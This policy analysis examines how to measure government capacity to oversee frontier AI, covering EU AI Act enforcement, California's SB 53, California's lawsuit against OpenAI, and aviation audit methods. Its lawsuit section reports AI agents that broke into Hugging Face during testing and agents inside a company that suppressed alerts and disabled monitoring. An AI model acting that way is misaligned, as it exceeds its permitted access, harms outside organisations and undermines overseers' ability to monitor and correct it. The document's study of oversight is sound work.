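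The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. That delay matters little for frontier models, which developers replace every few months.

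The AI Office usually starts with a written request for information, though it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information the company must supply, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If documents aren't enough, the European Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for a company to prepare its model for the test. When it appoints an expert, the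 Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

On paper, this goes further than any voluntary arrangement. A developer that refused the Commission would risk a fine, whereas the UK institute had no remedy when it lost early access to new American models in September.

Under the same regulation, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it has prima facie evidence of an infringement and sees an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the EU market. Except for China, none of the other jurisdictions among the six comes as close to having a power to stop the release of a frontier model, though this power applies only within the EU.

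A fine takes longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

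### "Simple request for information"

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about severe risks.

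Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). These questions cover much of what outsiders could not learn from the companies' published frameworks.

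The number of information requests the EU sent to AI companies is a poor guide to how much safety oversight took place. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. But according to Euractiv, the security questions went to some of the most advanced developers, while the copyright questions went to more than 30 firms, so the figure of 30 mostly measures interest in training data.

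It is also debatable whether a simple request counts as an enforcement action. Companies have a legal duty to answer, but according to Euractiv, a company that ignores the first letter can be fined only after the Commission sends a second.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells the Euronews report, the Commission had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen said the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August letters covered the same subjects, so these may be the same requests, and a count of enforcement actions based on press coverage could easily include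 them twice.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act generally exempts developers' pre-release testing, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays the New York Times' view that the break-in falls into a murky area for enforcement. But the Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to address the risk of losing control of them, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), and they can hardly do that if their duties begin only at release. If the exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers will start too late for incidents like last summer's.

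The AI Office may also struggle to use its powers. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. But the Office has added more ways to hear of problems, with a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

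### Eight authorities, nine, or 2,000

National authorities enforce the AI Act's rules on most other AI systems. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which investigates products and can penalise companies, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify products. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

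According to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 states had designated both kinds of authority by 17 June 2026, 12 had partly done so and six had designated neither. In at least three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia), the national law took effect after the deadline, so at most six states were on time.

Other sources give quite different numbers:

- **Seven, then eight.** The Commission lists each country's "single point of contact", the office that deals with the public and other governments. Technology's Legal Edge's *Ready Set Regulate Ireland's New National AI Office and Competent Authorities* (2025) counted seven in September 2025. By March 2026 there were eight, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision.
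- **About 2,000.** This figure comes from the law firm behind CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. It is so high apparently because it includes the many existing bodies that check products of all kinds.

Only five countries are on both the Commission's list of eight and the Future of Life Institute's list of nine. Denmark, for example, had a law in force on the day of the deadline but was missing from the Commission's list the following spring.

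None of these lists includes the authorities' staff numbers, although the AI Act requires the authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. Ireland assigned the role to 15 existing bodies, which presumably have staff, but not necessarily staff who understand AI. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, earlier than almost any other country, but the Future of Life Institute lists Spain as only partly ready because its notifying authority had only been proposed.

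The missing authorities matter less for frontier models than they seem to, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly. The EU has also postponed its rules for many high-risk AI systems until December 2027, so an authority with no staff today has some time to hire.

### Turning a company's framework into a duty

California's SB 53 differs from the EU's list of powers by making a company follow its own safety framework. The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

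If a company's framework promises to test every new model for cyber abilities before release, skipping the test would violate SB 53, and California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, the company would have broken only a pledge and perhaps received some bad press. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days.

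This approach is flexible because legislators don't have to guess which tests will make sense in two years. Its weakness is that companies write their own rules. Vague promises are hard to break, so SB 53 gives companies a reason to weaken their wording. xAI and Google DeepMind both softened their frameworks in 2025, although the timing alone doesn't show that the law was the reason.

Whether a developer has broken SB 53 can depend on how its own framework is worded. In an early dispute in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently over long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. If the framework had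 no legal force, the dispute might not have arisen, and it would have mattered much less. The allegation was not an enforcement action, though, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also builds on frameworks, but the EU sets more of their content. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk, explain which risks they will accept, and give the AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show by other means that it does. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

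Signing the code is more than a pledge, because the Commission has to take a company's commitments under it into account when setting a fine. A count of signatures doesn't show this difference, and it is easy to confuse one code with another when counting. According to Xinhua, more than 180 organisations have signed an EU code on AI transparency, but that code covers the labelling of AI-generated content.

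### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint centres on the July break-in at Hugging Face, which allegedly involved about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days.

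The two grounds Xinhua reports are California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither was written for AI, so an analyst who searched the state's laws for "artificial intelligence", as Stanford HAI did, would probably have missed both.

Bonta had reasons to prefer the older laws to SB 53. SB 53 treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss of control kills or injures someone, although it has a separate category for models that deceive their developer to evade its controls. SB 53 also relies mainly on penalties, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

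In the unfair competition claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If a court agrees, a voluntary promise that carries no penalty of its own could still cost a company money, because customers and the public relied on it.

The size of the penalty is hard to predict because the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and it is unclear what the court will count as a violation. If it counted each of 80 safety failures against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. The orders to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than either penalty.

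If the complaint is accurate, the investigation has already produced information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an incident, but this is still the best available evidence that a developer tells an authority with legal powers things it doesn't tell the public. Bonta's office moved quickly for a legal process. It announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued 47 days later.

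OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. The lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to publish such reports, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But the allegation about unreported incidents suggests that silence is risky too.

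As of early December, the case had barely begun and the allegations were unproven. A court may take years to decide whether testing an AI model carelessly can be a public nuisance. A count of enforcement actions would already include the lawsuit, and would stay the same if OpenAI won.

### Italy's €15 million fine

In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data because it suspected that ChatGPT was breaking European privacy law. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored access about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check.

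In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matter and ordered it to run a public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed it. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

A count of fines would have gained one for Italy in 2024 and should have dropped it in 2026. Italy's 2023 order imposed no fine on OpenAI, yet it changed the product within a month. The authority did this with a general privacy law and no special ability to test AI models, though the changes it wanted, such as adding a privacy notice, were fairly simple. Making a company prove that its agents can't escape from a test is much harder.

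Florida sued OpenAI before California did, filing a complaint against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. It alleges that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and collects children's data without proper parental oversight, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A list of state lawsuits against OpenAI would include both suits, but only California's is mainly about how the company tests and controls its most advanced models.

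### What does it mean if nobody has been fined?

The only known actions under the EU's new powers are information requests, and no fine has followed so far. The lack of fines could mean that companies comply, that the AI Office is weak, that the powers are too new, or that the threat of a fine already works. A high number of fines would be just as ambiguous. For example, a regulator that catches 5% of 100 violations and one that catches half of ten would each impose five fines, but the second is far better at catching violations and has a better-behaved industry.

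Full compliance is the easiest explanation to rule out for the lack of fines in the EU. According to Euractiv, many developers had published only a cursory summary of their training data, or none, when the AI Office gained its powers. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the required form. Compliance with the safety rules is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see whether a safeguard is missing the way they can with a form. A lack of fines would be decent evidence of compliance only if the Commission had evaluated developers thoroughly and reported that it found nothing wrong.

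The newness of the AI Office's powers explains much of the absence of fines. The Commission also enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, which began to bind the largest online platforms in August 2023. It issued its first fine under that act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about 28 months later. At the same pace, the first fine for a general-purpose model would come around the end of 2028, so four months without one is almost no evidence either way about whether the AI Office is weak. Its response to known problems is a better test for now. If a developer gives an evasive answer about a serious incident and the AI Office has sent only more letters a year later, weakness will be the likelier explanation.

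The effect of a power is hardest to see when the threat of using it is enough. Virkkunen said that some developers received no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months. Those companies may have been the most cooperative, but they add nothing to the count of requests. Something similar may have happened in California in September 2025, when Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety and by steps OpenAI had taken after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide (Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). The family's lawsuit, bad publicity and the attorney general's interest all pushed OpenAI in the same direction, so nobody can say how much the state's powers contributed.

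To detect this kind of influence, researchers could check whether companies changed their practices shortly before a legal deadline or soon after a request, and whether companies outside the law's reach made the same changes. They could try this with the August letters, which asked about outside evaluators' access, because METR and the UK institute can observe that access directly. If developers that received the questions start offering evaluators better terms and similar developers that didn't receive them do not, the letters probably helped. But Virkkunen would not say which companies received the safety questions, so for now only the Commission and the companies could make the comparison.

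## What would measure oversight capacity better, and when is a count enough?

Comparisons of that kind take months and often need information that only a regulator holds, whereas one person can count the world's AI safety institutes in an afternoon. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used 130 yes-or-no indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. This required 3,120 judgements and a search for documents to support them, compared with 193 judgements to record whether each member of the United Nations has an institute.

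### The case for counting

A count is simple enough that people can repeat it every year under the same rule and critics can check it line by line. A reader who doubts a complicated index usually has to accept or reject it as a whole.

A body also has to exist before it can grow. A legislature can increase an existing institute's budget with one amendment, and a director in post can start hiring, but a country without an institute has neither the budget nor the director. Britain's taskforce, for example, had little capacity in April 2023 but later grew substantially.

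Joining the international network is a cheap first step for poorer countries, whose specialists can then meet those of other members and take part in joint tests. The World Internet Conference researchers suggest international participation as a starting point for lower-income countries, although only three of the 24 countries in their sample are lower-income (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). Joining does not automatically lead to closer cooperation. Fourteen of the 24 countries have fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, but only seven have them for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises.

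Pledges can make later legislation easier. Once most leading developers publish safety frameworks, a legislator who wants to require them no longer has to prove that companies can produce them. California's SB 53 followed roughly this path, and its sponsors could have used a count of existing frameworks to see how many companies did not yet have one.

Publishing comparisons may also push governments to improve. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* makes this argument for the AGILE Index, a Chinese-led assessment of more than 40 countries. It takes as a sign that transparency drives progress the fact that countries that publish data on their AI governance score markedly higher on institutional maturity. This is weak evidence, because countries with mature institutions have more to publish, and researchers can more easily find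 and credit what a country has published. The index's more useful finding is a gap of over 40 percentage points between high- and middle-income countries in their capacity to implement regulation.

A count is enough when the question is whether something exists. It can show whether the idea of a government testing body has spread since 2023, whether EU states designated their authorities on time, or how many companies published the framework they had promised. A count of zero is also more informative than a count of one, because a country with no testing body of any kind can't examine a model, while a country with one may or may not be able to. A falling count is worth noticing for the same reason, since an institute that has closed can no longer test models.

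A count can't show whether a particular body could detect a dangerous model and stop its release. It also can't show whether a finance minister should spend the next million pounds on engineers or lawyers.

### Five better measures

To answer those questions, an observer can measure the resources behind each of the three parts of oversight capacity.

| Measure | Unit | Source | How it can mislead |
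|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Full-time staff able to design or run a test, per major model release | Annual accounts, staff lists | Policy staff relabelled as technical; vacant posts included |
| Money released | Amount spent on oversight in one completed year | Audited accounts | Trade promotion or idle computers counted as oversight |
| Depth of access | Tester-days with an unreleased model, plus the conditions | Test reports, developers' model documents | Long access to an early or weaker version |
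| Independence | Share of completed tests published within 90 days, and who could veto them | Contracts, publication logs | Only harmless findings published |
| Usable powers | Days needed to obtain a model or halt a release | Statutes, procedures, case records | Powers that nobody has the staff to use |

Staff numbers mean little unless they are compared with the workload. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, recommends that countries work out how many safety staff they need based on the size and complexity of their aviation, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Likewise, if the number of major AI releases doubles, an institute with the same headcount has half as much staff time for each.

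A headcount also doesn't show turnover, so recording how many of the testers were already there two years earlier helps. GovAI, a research organisation, lists both Google DeepMind and the UK institute in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) among the places people went after its training programmes.

The number of days is not enough to measure evaluators' access to a model, because the number of testers also matters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a short period, evaluators can try simple prompts and look for obvious weaknesses. A longer period lets them offer more assurance, but the developer has to supervise them for longer and may have to delay its launch. The paper assumes that the number of testers stays the same, so more days mean more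 expert hours. In practice, the number of testers varies. Ten testers who work for five days put in 50 tester-days, while two who work for 15 days put in only 30.

The record should also state the terms of access, such as which version the testers had. Otherwise a developer that offered a month with an early checkpoint would score better than one that offered a week with the finished model.

Independence is the hardest of the five to measure. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that relying on companies for access can lead to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The best evidence of independence is what happens to unwelcome findings, so the table uses publication as the measure. Observers could also count staff moves between an institute and the developers, but these can bring expertise as well as divided loyalties.

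A good way to measure a legal power is to estimate how long it takes to use, because developers replace their models quickly. If an authority needs two years in court to stop a release, its power is nearly useless against a model that will be obsolete in six months. The estimate should include the authority's internal steps, such as finding an engineer who can write up the evidence.

### Adding the scores, or taking the lowest

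Suppose researchers score two invented institutes from 0 to 1 on each measure, where 1 means enough for the job. They could combine the scores for staff (S), money (M), access (A), independence (I) and powers (P) in three ways:

- **Average:** (S + M + A + I + P) ÷ 5
- **Lowest:** min(S, M, A, I, P)
- **Product:** S × M × A × I × P

| Invented scores | Institute X | Institute Y |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 0.9 | 0.6 |
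| Money released | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Depth of access | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Independence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Usable powers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.58** |
| **Lowest** | **0.1** | **0.5** |
| **Product** | **0.032** | **0.065** |

X has the higher average because its large budget and staff make up for its lack of access. But its testers rarely see an unreleased model, so they have little to spend the money on. Y's lowest score is higher than X's, and the product of its scores is twice as large.

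The choice of rule also affects what a government would try to improve. Raising X's staff score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds 0.02 to its average, and so does raising its access score from 0.1 to 0.2. But the higher access score would double both the product and the lowest score, while the higher staff score would increase the product by only 11% and leave the lowest score unchanged.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, supports the weakest-link view because it treats expertise, independence and enforcement as each necessary for a central safety body.

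However, using only the lowest score discards a lot of information. Rost rated several oversight arrangements on six criteria, from "strong" to "failing". The UK institute got one "failing", for its lack of power over developers, three "strained" and two "adequate". Companies' voluntary commitments got four "failing" and two "strained". The two would tie on their lowest rating, although the UK institute did better on most of the criteria. Rost avoids this by publishing all six ratings without a total, though the ratings are one person's judgements.

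A minimum also depends entirely on one score, which may be the least reliable. If researchers underestimated Y's money score by 0.4, its overall score would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Multiplying uses all the scores, but the result shrinks as measures are added. Five scores of 0.6 multiply to 0.078 and ten multiply to 0.006, so splitting each measure in two would make every institute look far worse.

A reasonable compromise is to average the measures that can substitute for each other, then take the lowest of that average and the remaining scores. Money can buy staff or contractors, but neither money nor staff can replace access or legal powers. The formula would be min(A, (S + M) ÷ 2, I, P), which gives 0.1 for X and 0.55 for Y. Publishing the five separate scores beside the result would preserve the information that the minimum discards.

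The World Internet Conference researchers used another method to stop strengths from hiding a gap, setting conditions for each of five tiers instead of adding up points. However many strategies it has, a country can reach the top two tiers for control over AI deployment only if an authority has moved to suspend, withdraw or restrict a system since 2024. Five of the 24 countries did so.

The tiers draw on broad evidence, however, which can include action by a privacy regulator and adversarial tests that a developer publishes on its own model. They therefore measure the readiness of a whole country, including its companies, and are less useful for judging its overseers.

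### How aviation audits its overseers

Aviation has long used both additive and weakest-link scores. Since 1999, ICAO has audited the national authorities that license pilots and inspect airlines. Between 2022 and 2024, its auditors worked from a list of 790 standard questions and asked each authority for evidence. If the evidence falls short, ICAO marks the answer unsatisfactory and keeps the finding open until the country has fixed the problem and ICAO has checked the proof. Many of the auditors are on loan from other countries, so the audit is partly a peer review. ICAO (2025) lists 31 countries that lent experts for short periods.

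A country's score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply to it. ICAO compared the average scores of 159 countries over ten years.

| Part of the oversight system | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Responsible authorities and their resources | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
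| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The last three rows cover what authorities do with the system they have set up, and ICAO also reports them as a separate "implementation" score. Their scores rose by an average of 3.7 points, compared with 9.6 for the first five. Countries apparently found it easier to write rules and train staff than to get safety problems fixed. The overall average rose again in 2025, but resolving problems, qualified staff and surveillance remained the weakest areas, according to Asian Aviation.

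The results also give some support to founding institutions first. In eastern and southern Africa, the score for aviation law rose from 59% to 74% over the decade, and the score for resolving safety problems rose from 24% to 38%. Practice improved alongside the law, though 38% is still poor.

Repeated audits can also detect decline, which a count of authorities would miss. When ICAO compared countries' latest audits with their previous ones, scores had risen in 50 cases and fallen in 39, and the average fall was 15 points.

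ICAO's score, like any additive score, can hide a serious gap. If 700 questions applied to a country and it failed all 70 on resolving safety problems but passed the rest, it would score 90%. ICAO partly guards against this with a separate warning, the "significant safety concern", which its *Safety Audit Results* describes as a sign that a country isn't providing sufficient oversight. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns remained unresolved in six countries.

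A mediocre score can also look more alarming than it is. New Zealand scored 70.05% in its 2025 audit, down from its previous audit and close to the 2024 world average of 68.67%. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported that the audit found no significant safety issues. The score means that ICAO found the evidence unsatisfactory on about 30% of the questions, some of which matter much more than others. The authority was describing its own result, but it is right that this doesn't mean 30% of flights are unsafe.

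The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses other countries' aviation authorities and, under its *IASA Results Definitions*, places a country in Category 2 if it finds even one of the listed deficiencies, such as inadequate laws or poorly trained technical staff. The FAA downgraded Malaysia's authority, which had held Category 1 since 2003, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Malaysia was back in Category 1 by April 2025, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

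OPSGROUP's *The Mexican Downgrade* points out how much detail this rule discards. The FAA's checklist for operating regulations alone runs to 19 pages, yet a country can only pass or fail. That suits the FAA, which has to decide whether to let a country's airlines expand their services to the United States, but it is less helpful to an authority that wants to know how far it has fallen short. The checklists are more useful for that, and AI researchers could adapt them. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor's Checklist* (2025), for example, has 15 pages on the qualifications and training of technical staff.

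The audits' effect on safety is hard to determine. Fatal accidents have fallen since 1999 even though air traffic has grown, but ICAO also credits better technology and other safety measures. The audits have at least shown countries where their oversight is weak. Nobody can yet do this systematically for AI institutes.

### Testing whether an overseer catches problems

An audit mainly checks that an authority has the right staff, procedures and records. AI safety institutes are few enough that outsiders could also test how well they perform.

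The time between an institute's request for a model and its first access is easy to measure, but the figures should include refusals. If an institute requests ten models, gets two after three days each and is refused the other eight, its average wait is only three days, but its success rate is 20%. It could improve both figures by requesting only the models it expects to get, so the institute's request log should also list the major releases it didn't request.

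The same log would show what share of major releases the institute tested beforehand. Outsiders know roughly how many models the UK institute has tested, but not how many it missed. Rost notes that no one has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide early access. Someone outside the institute should decide which releases are major, preferably before it is clear which ones the institute will test. The log should also name the models it missed, because an institute that tests nine out of ten may have missed the most dangerous one.

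Testing achieves little if developers ignore the results. For each serious finding, an institute could record the date, what it recommended, how the developer responded and the result of a retest, much as ICAO does with its audit findings. If the institute reported eight serious problems before release and confirmed that developers had fixed five, outsiders would learn far more than from a count of models tested.

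This measure is easy to game, because an institute could report trivial faults that developers are happy to fix. A low number of findings might mean that the models were safe. A developer may also have planned a change before the institute suggested it. A reviewer could check the developer's earlier release plan, and if it didn't include the new safeguard, the finding probably mattered.

The most direct test is an exercise with planted faults. Organisers would train a set of models, give some of them a hidden dangerous behaviour, and ask the institute to find which ones. Suppose ten of 20 models have a planted fault, and the institute identifies eight of them but flags three of the ten clean models. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 30%. The clean models are essential, because without them an institute could get a perfect score by flagging every model. Small exercises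 also leave a lot of uncertainty. With eight detections out of ten, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The exercise could continue after the institute finds a fault. Its staff would contact the authority with legal powers, which would prepare an order against the developer, and the organisers would time each step. This would test all three parts of oversight capacity together. The World Internet Conference researchers cite a precedent from public health, a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 that tested how several countries would share information and mobilise staff in an outbreak.

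Even a perfect result would have limits, because organisers can plant only the faults they can think of. Rost contrasts AI testing with nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of nuclear material without needing to match the abilities of what they inspect. AI testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one. A model trained for an exercise may also be worse at hiding its abilities than a real one.

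### Capacity that nobody can publish

Some of the evidence for these measures has to stay secret. If an institute published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same. But secrecy can also protect a weak institute from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell when that is the reason for it.

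An index built on public documents can miss secret capacity. The World Internet Conference assessors recorded a "No" whenever they found no evidence in the sources they had listed. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* handles this better by recording missing evidence, along with the search for sources and the cutoff date. Adding "not public" as a third answer would distinguish an institute that keeps its computing power secret from one that has none.

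Aviation security offers a model for what to publish. ICAO audits how well countries oversee aviation safety and security, and it publishes the world averages. At the end of 2024, the security average was 72%, but the average for quality control, which includes countries' own inspections and tests of their security measures, was 56%. ICAO names the six countries with unresolved safety concerns. For security, it publishes only the totals, 24 concerns in 11 countries, and posts the details on a secure portal. This lets the public see how serious the problem is without revealing which airports are vulnerable to attack.

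Countries can still delay these reviews. They asked to postpone about 30% of the security audits planned for 2022 to 2024, often too late for ICAO to audit another country instead. A government that expects a bad result has a reason to delay. If AI institutes review one another, they should publish which reviews were postponed and why.

No existing body is ideal for verifying what AI institutes keep secret. National audit offices are independent of ministers and routinely handle confidential records, but few of their staff could judge a test of a frontier model. Another country's institute would have the expertise, but the White House's intervention in September 2026 showed that even close allies may not share access to models. Institutes that expect to review each other may also be lenient. METR and similar organisations have the skills but depend on developers' cooperation for much of their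 work. The best arrangement may be for a national audit office to lead the review, borrow testers from several of these organisations, and give the full report to a parliamentary committee that can handle secrets.

The reviewers would need to reveal little to the public. Suppose Institute Y keeps its access score secret. Outsiders know only that this score is between 0 and 1. Y's score for money is 0.5, so its lowest score could be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the reviewers certify that the access score is at least 0.5, outsiders can conclude that Y's lowest score is 0.5 without learning which models it tested or how.
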